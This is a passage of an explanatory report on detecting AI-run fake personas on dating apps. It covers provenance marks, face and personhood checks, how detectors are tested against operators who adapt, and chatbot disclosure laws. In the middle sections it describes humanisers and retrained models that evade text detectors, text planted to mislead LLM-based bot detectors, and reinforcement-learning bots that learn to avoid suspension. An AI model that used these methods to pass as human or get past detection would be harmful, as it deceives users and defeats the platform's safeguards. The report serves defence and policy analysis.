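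A credential from an image generator is good evidence that a profile photo went through AI, but an honest dater's photo would also have one if they used the same tool to remove a lamp post. A credential from a camera shows that a device captured the picture. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photos this way, according to daily.dev's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. A camera credential rules out some generated portraits, but a scammer can steal a signed photo of a stranger, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen.

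Most photos on a dating profile will have no credential. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* warns that uploading, downloading, editing, converting or sharing a file can strip the credential, and a screenshot doesn't include it. A messenger that shrinks photos before sending them may therefore remove the credential accidentally.

Watermarks inside the picture are more durable than attached credentials because most ordinary changes leave them readable, though compression, cropping and added noise can still degrade them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the company therefore puts both a credential and Google's SynthID mark on its images. Recipients can check these marks without anyone's permission. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector for images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

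A mark showing that a match's portrait was AI-generated is useful evidence. If a check finds no mark, the picture could still come from a generator that adds none, have a mark that compression damaged, or be a stolen photo of a real person. A dating app is better placed than its users to check because it receives the file first. It could read the credential on upload, before its software shrinks the picture, and show other users the result.

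### Numbers, documents and faces

Certifying that an account belongs to a person works even when messages are short or encrypted, because nobody has to read the messages. The checks differ in what an operator has to obtain for each new account.

Verifying a phone number shows only that somebody could receive a code on it. WhatsApp requires a number for every account and still bans millions of Indian accounts a month, so numbers are evidently cheap enough to replace.

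An identity document links an account to a legal person, but that person may not be the one using it. Scam compounds buy other people's documents cheaply. An app can require a live face scan that matches the document, so the operator also needs the document's owner. The app then holds the user's name and birth date, and people without identity documents cannot join.

Tinder's Face Check asks new users for a short video selfie and doesn't require an identity document (Match Group, *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real*, 2025). The software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, compares the face with the profile photos, and looks for the same face on other accounts. By October 2025, Tinder required Face Check for new users in seven countries and California. LADbible reported its extension to the UK in 2026, and DatingNews reported its arrival on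 Hinge, another Match Group app.

Searching for duplicate faces is harder than comparing two pictures. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, searching 50 million stored faces would produce about 50 false matches for each honest new user. The app must then require a much closer match, which lets more true duplicates through, or limit the search to suspicious accounts.

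Match Group says that users' exposure to potential "bad actors" fell by more than 60% and reports of them by more than 40%. These are the best published figures on a face check's effect, and they have several weaknesses:

- Match Group measured the effect of Face Check together with other recent safety changes and gave no separate figure for it. Some later coverage, including The Record's *Tinder Face Check tool expanding to more states*, credited Face Check with the whole fall.
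- The exposure figure comes from a sample of profile views, and "bad actors" includes spammers, scammers and bots. A persona that Match Group failed to recognise would not count as exposure, either before or after.
- If exposure fell by 60% and reports by 40%, users made about 50% more reports for each remaining bad actor they saw. The accounts that left may have been ones few people bothered to report, or many reports may concern honest users.
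- Match Group has a commercial interest in the result. The Record notes that Tinder's paying users reportedly fell by 7% in 2024, and the company has presented the check as a reason to trust the app.

A large fall is still plausible because Face Check makes bulk registration harder. An operator who wanted 4,700 personas on Tinder would need thousands of faces that the software accepted as live and matching. But a check at registration doesn't cover existing accounts, so an operator's old accounts become more valuable. Mashable's *Tinder responds to viral video about tricking facial scan* (2026) reports that a video maker fooled the check on Tinder and then did the same on Hinge. Hinge's product chief, Ben Celebicic, told Mashable that no single product would fully stop people from getting around it.

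### Personhood credentials and World ID

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a general way to certify that somebody is human without learning who they are. The idea grew out of earlier proof-of-personhood schemes, which blockchain projects used to stop one person from posing as many. One of these, Idena, runs a Turing test on its participants, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on the same idea. The system that Adler and colleagues describe has three parties: a user, an issuer such as a government or another trusted institution, and the services that want to know whether the user is a person. In outline, it works like this:

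1. The issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. It might look at documents, meet the applicant or scan a part of the body.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret, and the issuer adds a matching entry to its list of valid credentials.
3. When a dating app asks for proof, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of mathematics that convinces the app that the phone holds a secret on the list without showing which one.
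4. The phone also sends a pseudonym calculated from the secret and the app's name. The same app always receives the same pseudonym from a given user, while two different apps receive pseudonyms they cannot connect.

The pseudonym lets the app limit each person to one account and enforce bans. A spammer who loses a phone number can buy another, but a person banned under a credential cannot use it to return, so the operator must find another person. If there are several independent issuers, one person might collect more than one credential. Five issuers could allow up to five accounts per person, which still prevents anyone from holding thousands.

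World ID is the best-known system of roughly this kind. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises and issues a cryptographic credential. Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it and also runs OpenAI, so he has a stake both in models that can imitate people and in a service that certifies people as human. After a pilot in Japan, Tinder made a World ID badge available worldwide in April 2026, as Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* reported. The badge is optional and requires an Orb scan. Match Group's figures date from 2025, so they don't measure the worldwide badge's effect on fake accounts.

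Each company that uses World ID chooses the level of verification it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). One level uses only a selfie, and devtake, a technology news site, notes that this weakens the guarantee of one credential per person. Zoom's planned check is stricter. It compares the Orb's enrolment picture, a live scan from the user's device and the current video frame before showing a "Verified Human" badge, according to Particle.news' *World Rolls Out Major World ID Upgrade*.

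### Verified people who are not doing the writing

All these checks establish something about a person at one moment, and none establishes who composes the messages.

| Check | What an operator needs for a new account | If the verified person lets software write | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A number | Passes | Few people |
| Identity document alone | A bought, stolen or borrowed document | Passes | People without papers |
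| Live face matched to photos | A cooperating person, or a fake the software accepts | Passes | People without a suitable phone, or whose looks have changed |
| Personhood credential | A credential from a person the service has not banned | Passes | Depends on the issuer: people without papers, or far from an Orb |

The gig workers in the April network would have passed every check in the table, even though a model drafted their replies. An app could repeat the face check each month or at random moments. This would catch accounts that are now used by someone else, but not an owner who passes the check and then lets a program write the messages.

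Letting software act for a person is sometimes legitimate, which makes a rule against it difficult. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) argues that bots and humans lie on a spectrum. World's AgentKit lets verified people pass their proof of being human to AI agents, so that a shop or website can confirm that a real person is behind a purchase. On a dating app, the same proof could come from software, so the app would have to check separately whether a person is present.

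Operators can also rent identities. A person with no interest in dating loses little by lending a credential for a fee, so the one-account limit mainly sets the rental price. Each ban uses up a rented credential, so the operator must keep recruiting. This could be a serious expense for a mass operation like the April network if it had to use somebody else's app. It may hardly matter to a scam compound, which can force 260 trafficked workers to use their own faces to get credentials. The one-account limit would still stop each worker from running ten profiles.

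Theft does more damage under a strict limit on credentials per person than under a loose one. Someone can replace a phone number that a scammer has misused, but a person whose only credential is stolen may find that a service has already banned it. The issuer needs a way to cancel the old credential and issue another, but a person who sold a credential could also get a replacement by reporting it stolen.

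A face check admits people without identity documents. An issuer that scans irises would too, if they could reach an Orb. A government issuer that relies on passports would exclude them, so they would need another issuer that accepted a different proof, such as a meeting in person.

### Privacy objections and replies

Tinder deletes the selfie video soon after the check but keeps an encrypted face map and face vector. It calls these non-reversible, meaning nobody should be able to reconstruct the picture from them. Anyone who holds them and the matching software could still recognise the person in a new scan, and people cannot change their faces after a data breach. A dating app's records may also reveal someone's sexual orientation. Match Group says it stores the data solely to verify new photos, detect fraud and prevent duplicate accounts. This defence is partly sound, because an app that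 kept no face data could not detect the same face on a second account.

The objection is stronger for iris scans. According to devtake, authorities in Spain, Portugal, Germany, Brazil and Hong Kong have ordered World's operators to suspend scanning or delete data. Personhood credentials do not have to use biometrics, and Adler and colleagues designed them so that services learn nothing about the user except that they are a person. A dating app therefore could not use the credential to connect a profile to a name. The issuer, however, still meets the applicant and can refuse or cancel a credential. If many services required one, a government could lock someone it disliked out of much of the internet. Having several competing issuers would reduce that power, but it would also let some people hold more than one credential.

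A verification badge can also mislead. It makes a scam syndicate worker who holds a verified account more convincing, and a recipient may take "verified human" to mean "honest". Apps can word the badge more narrowly, for example as "face matched photos in March", though the narrower wording may attract fewer users.

Keeping verification optional protects people who cannot or will not take part, but it makes a missing badge much weaker evidence that an account is a persona. If 5% of honest users and no personas had a badge, lacking one would multiply the odds that an account was a persona by only 1.05. If 95% of honest users had one, the factor would be 20, but the other 5% would look like bots to everyone they wrote to.

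## Testing a detector against operators who adapt

Researchers usually score a detector on a fixed collection of accounts or texts, whose makers cannot react to it. Once a platform puts the detector to work, operators notice which of their accounts disappear and run the next batch differently. A platform can estimate how well a detector will last in four steps:

1. Train the detector on some models, personas, languages and time periods, and test it on others.
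2. Set the threshold for the false positive rate that the platform will actually use.
3. Let a test team attack the detector over several rounds.
4. Keep measuring after launch.

### Models the detector has never seen

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) measured how much a detector depends on knowing which model wrote the text. They generated 505,159 tweet-style posts with GPT and Llama models. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's posts distinguished them from human tweets with 99.9% accuracy. They then retrained GPT-4o on ordinary tweets. Even a classifier trained on the new version's own posts reached only 72%, and GPTZero, with no special training, fell from 95% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

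A platform would not have the operator's private model to learn from. A classifier tested on posts from one retrained Llama model scored 86% when trained on that model's own posts, 78% when trained on posts from a closely related model, and at most 56% when trained on posts from models that nobody had retrained. A test that trains on some of a model's posts and holds out the rest would produce the 86% figure, which is a poor guide to how well the detector would work against an operator whose model is new to the platform.

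Personas and time periods need the same treatment. A single persona instruction cut the scores of the best LLM judges on Inverse Turing Bench from over 90% to under 60%. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models rewrite passages from US government agencies. On rewrites by 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had areas under the ROC curve of 0.37 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the AI versions. This happened even though the researchers had asked for stereotypical AI prose.

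### The false positive rate in use

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that buyers first cap the share of human text a detector may wrongly flag, then compare how much AI text each product misses under that cap. They tested this on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from four AI models. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI passages, depending on the model. With a cap of 0.5%, it missed all of them, because its scores were bunched so tightly that every threshold either flagged at least 0.7% of the human passages or flagged nothing. Pangram's detector missed less than 0.4% of the AI passages under the 0.5% cap.

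Even 0.5% is about 20 times the 0.024% that the example platform could accept for bans. To show with 95% confidence that a detector stays below 0.024%, the platform would need about 12,500 human conversations without one wrong flag. A detector exactly at the limit would have a one in 20 chance of passing this test. The platform would also need separate conversations for setting the threshold and checking it, or the result would look better than it should.

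### A test team that adapts

The test team acts as the operator, with volunteers in place of real users. In each round, the team learns only what a real operator could, mainly which of its accounts the platform has removed. The developers retrain the detector between rounds. For each round, the platform records the share of accounts caught, with the false positive rate held constant, and how much the team spent on each surviving account. A detector that drops from catching 80% of accounts to 60% and stays there is more useful than one that starts at 95% and falls to 10% by the third round, although the second would score higher in a single test.

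Masrour, Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram, published a small version of such a test in *DAMAGE* (2025). They studied 19 paraphrasing tools and humanisers (software that rewrites AI text so that detectors take it for human). They trained a detector to recognise the output, then trained a model specifically to beat that detector, and report that the detector still worked. But the same people built the detector and the attack, and an outsider might try something they had not thought of.

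### After launch

A detector's accuracy can fall even if operators change nothing. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) asked openly available language models to sort 2,000 accounts from the TwiBot-20 collection into bots and humans. The two models that could do the task scored 91% and 89%. When the researchers repeated the test about six months later, the scores were 85% and 79%. They suspect that updates to the models caused the drop.

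A platform can separate this kind of decline from evasion by scoring two sets of accounts every month. One set never changes, so a drop there means the detector has changed. The other is a fresh random sample that investigators check by hand, including accounts the detector did not flag. If results worsen only on the fresh sample, operators or users have changed. Investigators will still miss recent romance scams that look innocent, so the platform should correct its older figures as victims report them. Jabarian and Imas want routine audits with published results, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

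### What operators change

| What the operator changes | What weakens | What holds | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text, by paraphrasing or a casual style | Statistical detectors, watermarks, LLM judges | Links between accounts, requests for money | A small fee, and sometimes garbled facts |
| The timing of messages | Checks on reply speed and daily rhythm | Links between accounts, text pooled over many messages | Slower chats, which hurt most if users pay per message |
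| The account, by using an old, rented or stolen one | Account age, phone and identity checks | Shared devices, sudden changes in behaviour | Another purchase after each ban |
| The division of labour, by adding human workers | Text detectors, puzzles, video calls | Links between accounts, requests for money | Wages, or the running of a compound |
| The venue, by leaving the first platform | Everything that platform runs | The recipient's phone, the bank, the model supplier | Targets who refuse to move |

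Xiong and colleagues describe the contest as lopsided because attackers can easily vary their content, while defenders have to check it and lose trust when they flag wrongly. That fits the first two rows best. Software can wait in a thousand chats as easily as in one. But accounts and workers cost more with every persona, so a detector that forces an operator to spend on them limits the operation's size even if it catches few accounts.

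### Humanisers against commercial detectors

Rewriting the text is the easiest change for an operator to make, and researchers have measured it most often. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one humaniser. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used another on AI rewrites of 642 published abstracts. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector missed.

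| Text | Detector | Missed before humanising | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews of about 80 words (Jabarian and Imas) | GPTZero | 0.5–5% | 64–68% |
| Same | Pangram | 0–0.5% | 2.5–5% |
| Recent abstracts of about 180 words (Karr and colleagues) | GPTZero | 38% | 96% |
| Same | Pangram | 14% | 97% |

Pangram seemed almost unaffected by humanisers in 2025 but nearly useless against them in 2026. The studies used different humanisers, kinds of text and versions of the detector, so the cause is unclear, but a vendor's claim to resist humanisers covers only those that somebody has tested. Pangram says that some of its internal models catch humanised text almost perfectly, but that it does not release them because they also flag more human writing.

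Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that a model had only been asked to improve, while GPTZero flagged 49%. Someone who polishes a dating app message with a chatbot could therefore be more likely to be flagged than an operator who pays for a humaniser.

Humanisers vary widely in how well they evade detection. Wang, Zhu and Chen examined 11 commercial ones, using scores that seven commercial detectors had given their output. The average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for the least effective tool to 0.96 for the most effective. Each tool altered or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but with those left out, 10 of the 11 tools still changed something in at least a fifth of the documents. Such changes could expose a fake persona,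 for example if its sister's name changed between messages, though a short chat message contains few facts to alter.

The same study used an open humaniser to rewrite its AI versions of the government passages, then tested them on Jev, a general model that returns a probability for each answer to a question. When the question was who had produced the text, Jev detected 57% of the humanised passages at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 5% to 20% for four purpose-built detectors. The threshold for that false positive rate came from the test's own human passages. At an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

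An operator can also ask a model to imitate one person's style. The research group Epoch AI tested this with passages of about 500 words, using the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each caught at least 99% of passages written from a basic request. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of passages, GPTZero missed 11% and Originality.ai missed 18%.

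Private messages are far shorter than any of these texts. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words, without a humaniser, and the largest group was product reviews. Pangram missed at most 1.5% of the AI reviews and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones. These error rates are very low for such short text, but if 0.5% of messages came from a model, only about one flag in five would be correct.

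### Defending detectors built on language models

Language models that read whole accounts have their own weakness because the operator supplies the text they judge. Orenstein and Birman tested attacks that either rewrote the bots' posts or planted text in them to mislead the detecting model. No single defence restored the original accuracy against all the attacks.

The best defense tested was an ensemble. Several models vote on whether someone has tampered with an account's text. Suspicious accounts go to the detector with extra instructions about possible manipulation, and the rest go without them. Averaged over the two usable models, accuracy was 90% before the attack, 73% under attack and 86% with the ensemble. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from missed bots. The share of bots caught fell from 93% to 56% under attack and rose to 86% with the ensemble.

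The researchers tested the ensemble only against the simplest kind of rewriting, so its performance against a persistent operator is unknown. The ensemble also wrongly flagged 13% of human accounts, about the same as before the rewriting. If 0.5% of accounts were automated, roughly 3% of its flags would be correct.

### Bots that learn from being caught

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that adapt without a person directing them. The bots used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn rewards. They earned rewards for gaining human followers and shifting opinions, and lost points when a detector suspended an account. They could post, follow, like, stay inactive or start using a reserve account.

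The experiment ran for five days on a social network built for research. It had 80 bots and 225 human accounts, although only 86 of the participants were active. Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected were bots, and nobody told them whether they were right. They did not improve.

The researchers then compared the participants' reports with AI detectors and with combinations of the two. They retrained the detectors on part of the experiment's data and tested them on the rest.

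| Method | Flags that were correct | Bots caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, weighted by each reporter's accuracy | 67% | 51% | 0.582 |
| Best single AI detector | 71% | 79% | 0.749 |
| AI detectors combined | 83% | 68% | 0.745 |
| AI detectors and people's reports combined | 87% | 68% | 0.761 |

Adding people raised the share of correct flags by four points but caught no additional bots, which makes sense because participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots. La Gatta and colleagues report an F1 of 0.801 for another way of combining people with the detector, but the precision and recall they list for it (0.741 and 0.746) give an F1 of about 0.74.

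Retraining detectors each day on the accounts that participants had reported raised F1 by as much as 20% over a detector that never changed, though on some early days F1 fell. Retraining a detector on its own confident predictions raised F1 by 3% at most.

These scores are too optimistic for a real service. About half of the accounts in the scored set appear to have been bots, since a detector that flagged every account was right 51% of the time. More importantly, the bots had learned to avoid a different, simpler detector. La Gatta and colleagues ran the combined methods on the recorded data afterwards, so the bots never had a chance to adapt to them. The bots also posted in public, where many people could report the same account, whereas the people a persona messages privately do not know of one another.

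### Must detection lose as models improve?

Some researchers think that this contest has a known winner. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the argument in mathematical form. Let H(x) be the probability that a person writes a particular text x, and A(x) the probability that a model does. A perfect detector would know both numbers and always choose the likelier source. It would still be wrong whenever the less likely source had written the text. If human and AI texts are equally common, its average error is

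½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of |H(x) − A(x)| over all possible texts. TV is 0 if people and models write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time, and its area under the ROC curve cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68. The paper's estimates of TV shrank as models became more advanced. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes that detection is "a transient phenomenon", because training aims to make models write as people do.

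The formula is correct, but whether TV is approaching zero is an empirical question. Epoch AI's finding that text written from a basic request was still almost always detectable in 2026 is evidence against that. Companies train their models to be helpful and clear, not to write like a particular stranger on a dating app. Dawkins and colleagues show that an operator can deliberately close much of the gap, and retraining a model cost them $26 at most. The danger therefore comes less from general progress in models than from operators who work to make their text resemble human writing.

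The formula also describes a single observation, but a persona sends many messages. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved that as long as TV is above zero, enough independent samples make detection as reliable as desired. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so if a model halves TV, the detector needs four times as many messages. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that the two results do not conflict, because one describes the distributions moving closer together and the other how much evidence is needed to detect the remaining gap.

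Suppose one message gives a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.1 and detector scores follow normal distributions. Catching 90% of personas would take about 210 independent messages at a 1% false positive rate, or about 360 at the 0.024% rate needed for a ban. Personas in the April network sent an average of 36 messages a day, so a service that pooled each persona's messages would have 360 in ten days. A single recipient, who gets about seven a day, would need almost eight weeks. If the operator switched to a better model that halved the TV, the service would need 40 days and the recipient seven months.

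But messages from one writer are not independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, but dependence reduces the evidence each extra message adds. If lasting differences between human writers accounted for 1% of the variation in scores, 200 messages would carry the evidence of about 67 independent ones. At that level of dependence, no number of messages could carry more evidence than 100 independent ones, so the detector in the example would never reach the 210 it needs.

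Collecting more messages gives a more precise average score for one writer, but it cannot show that no human has the same average. Schnell stresses that human writing has no single distribution. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, but only 12% after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary.

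The overlap formula applies to whatever the detector observes. If that includes device records and links between accounts, making the messages sound more human does not reduce the differences there. Schnell contrasts a detector, which has to work with a finished text, with Turing's questioner, who can choose each question based on the last answer. A dater has this second advantage too. Hybrid accounts, run partly by software and partly by human workers, weaken both advantages, because a worker can answer the questions and the formula assumes that each text has only one kind of author.

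## What disclosure laws require

Disclosure laws require whoever runs an automated account, and so already knows it is automated, to say so, rather than leaving the platform or the recipient to detect it. Some of these laws apply only when the operator intends to deceive, others apply whenever a reasonable person could be misled, and a few apply regardless of what the recipient believes.

### California's BOT Act

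California's BOT Act took effect on 1 July 2019. It was the first US law of its kind, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), a law firm's guide. Under the Act's text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), using a bot is illegal only if four conditions hold:

1. All or nearly all of the account's activity is "not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates online with somebody in California.
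3. Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead that person about its being artificial.
4. The aim is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the messages, in order to bring about a sale or influence an election.

Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the Act. The Act doesn't specify the wording or timing of the notice, and it doesn't require a bot to answer honestly when asked whether it is a bot.

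The conditions on intent make a violation hard to prove. The Act doesn't cover a persona that pretends to be human but sells nothing and seeks no votes, or researchers' decoys that pose as victims to study scammers. It probably doesn't cover hybrid accounts either, because a worker who taps to send each suggested reply arguably causes the message.

The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but Perkins Coie notes that individuals cannot sue under the Act.

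The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes an early, much broader draft that covered any undisclosed bot meant to mislead, with no mention of sales or elections. Platforms would have had to let users report bots, respond quickly, and send the Attorney General regular figures. The legislature removed these duties. The final text still defines an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but it uses the term only to exempt such platforms' service providers, such as web hosts.

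AB 410, a 2025 California bill, would have restored some of what the legislature had cut. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required bots to identify themselves at the start and answer truthfully when asked, and it would also have removed the exemption. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee shelved it in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025). The legislature's summary of existing law in a September 2026 bill still described the original test of intent.

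### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The disclosure duty in California's SB 243 does not depend on intent. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, whoever makes the platform available in California must give clear notice that it is not human. The law excludes bots used only for customer service and certain video-game characters and voice assistants.

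Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

SB 243 also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that replaces this duty with broader ones. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires periodic notices to children and reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or expressing romantic interest in them. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones.

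The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the section that deletes the old ones has no date of its own, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. That appears to leave six months in which companies have no specific duty to remind children that they are talking to an AI. The general duty to notify anyone who could be misled still applies during those months.

New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025 and applies even when everyone knows the companion is an AI. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a spoken or written notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A private chat is often a few messages spread over a day, so it is unclear when a three-hour interaction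 begins or ends, and the daily notice would probably matter more than the three-hour one.

New York defines AI companions more narrowly than California does. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It must do all three. The law excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

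From 1 January 2027, a second New York law will bar companies from designing chatbots that pretend to be human in conversations with minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law also requires companies to check users' ages. Neither this law nor California's new children's rules protect adults, who are most of the targets of fake dating profiles.

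### Shops, professionals and the other states

Maine passed a much shorter law in 2025. FindLaw's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD* covers anyone who uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to trade with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human. The business must clearly notify the consumer that they are not dealing with a human. The law has no revenue threshold and does not require proof of intent. A violation counts as a violation of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, so Maine did not need a separate enforcement system.

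Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for example when it involves health data and advice on a personal decision. The state's consumer protection division can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation.

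California's AB 1609 regulates customer service chatbots only at businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. These businesses may not represent a chatbot as human, and they must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The notice must appear in the medium the chatbot uses, so a telephone bot must speak it. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue. The law also requires large companies to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day.

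Washington and Oregon also passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law requires notices that the chatbot is not human, and Oregon's lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation. Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

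Counts of these laws vary depending on which ones are included. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. It omits Maine and Utah, although both require disclosure in some conversations. LaCasse counts 12 by July, with Hawaii the latest. Many more could follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) found nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The tracker records required notices at intervals from once a day to every 30 minutes.

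### Federal action and pre-emption

Federal lawmakers have focused more on whether states may regulate AI than on disclosure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so those laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

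Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump had warned states not to do so. New York's governor signed the children's law anyway. Some federal bills include chatbot restrictions, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A bill that set a national rule could either extend disclosure requirements to every state or replace strong state laws with a weaker duty.

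### Europe's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two duties that are relevant to private messages. The first, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A studio that built a dating chatbot on another company's model would be the provider of that chatbot. The duty would also cover a studio outside the EU if it offered the chatbot there.

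The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The provider can omit it if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt. This exemption could cover a police decoy, but a private company's decoy would need some other legal basis.

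A single notice on the first day would do little for someone two months into a conversation. Gausen and colleagues point out that the AI Act and the BOT Act offer limited guidance on how to disclose reliably during a live conversation. People also stop noticing labels they see often, which would weaken New York's repeated notices.

The second duty requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The suppliers' watermarks described earlier are a response to this duty. It allows for technical limits and exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. An app that corrects a dater's spelling would probably be exempt, while one that writes the whole message would not.

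EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, though not for texts as short as most chat messages. National authorities enforce both duties, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

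California also has a marking law, and Governor Newsom signed an expansion of it in 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removes the law's threshold of one million monthly users and focuses on marks embedded in the content. The original law covered images, video and audio but not text, so it would help more with a persona's profile picture than with its messages.

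### China's rules on human-like AI

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content, including chatbot text that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required these services to tell users prominently that they were talking to an AI, and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. The final measures took effect in July 2026.

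The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably would not have protected the American customers of the China-based studio behind the April network.

### A support bot, a dating app and a scam centre

The table compares how each law would probably apply to three example operations, assuming that each has customers or victims in the relevant place. The first is a shop's website with a support bot called Emma, which has a photograph of a smiling woman and no notice that it is automated. The second is a dating app that fills its feed with AI personas while advertising real people, as the April network did. The third is a scam centre that uses both workers and software to steer people into fake investments.

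| Law | Support bot | Dating app | Scam centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | Only if it knowingly deceives customers to make a sale | Yes, for automated accounts | Possibly, for fully automated accounts |
| California SB 243 | Exempt | Yes | Doubtful on someone else's messenger |
| New York companion law | Exempt | Yes | Probably, for automated personas |
| Maine | Yes | Yes, for automated accounts | Possibly, for automated accounts |
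| EU Article 50 notice | Yes, unless the AI is obvious | Yes | Yes, for automated personas |
| Fraud and consumer protection law | Only if the deception matters to customers | Yes | Yes, whoever writes the messages |

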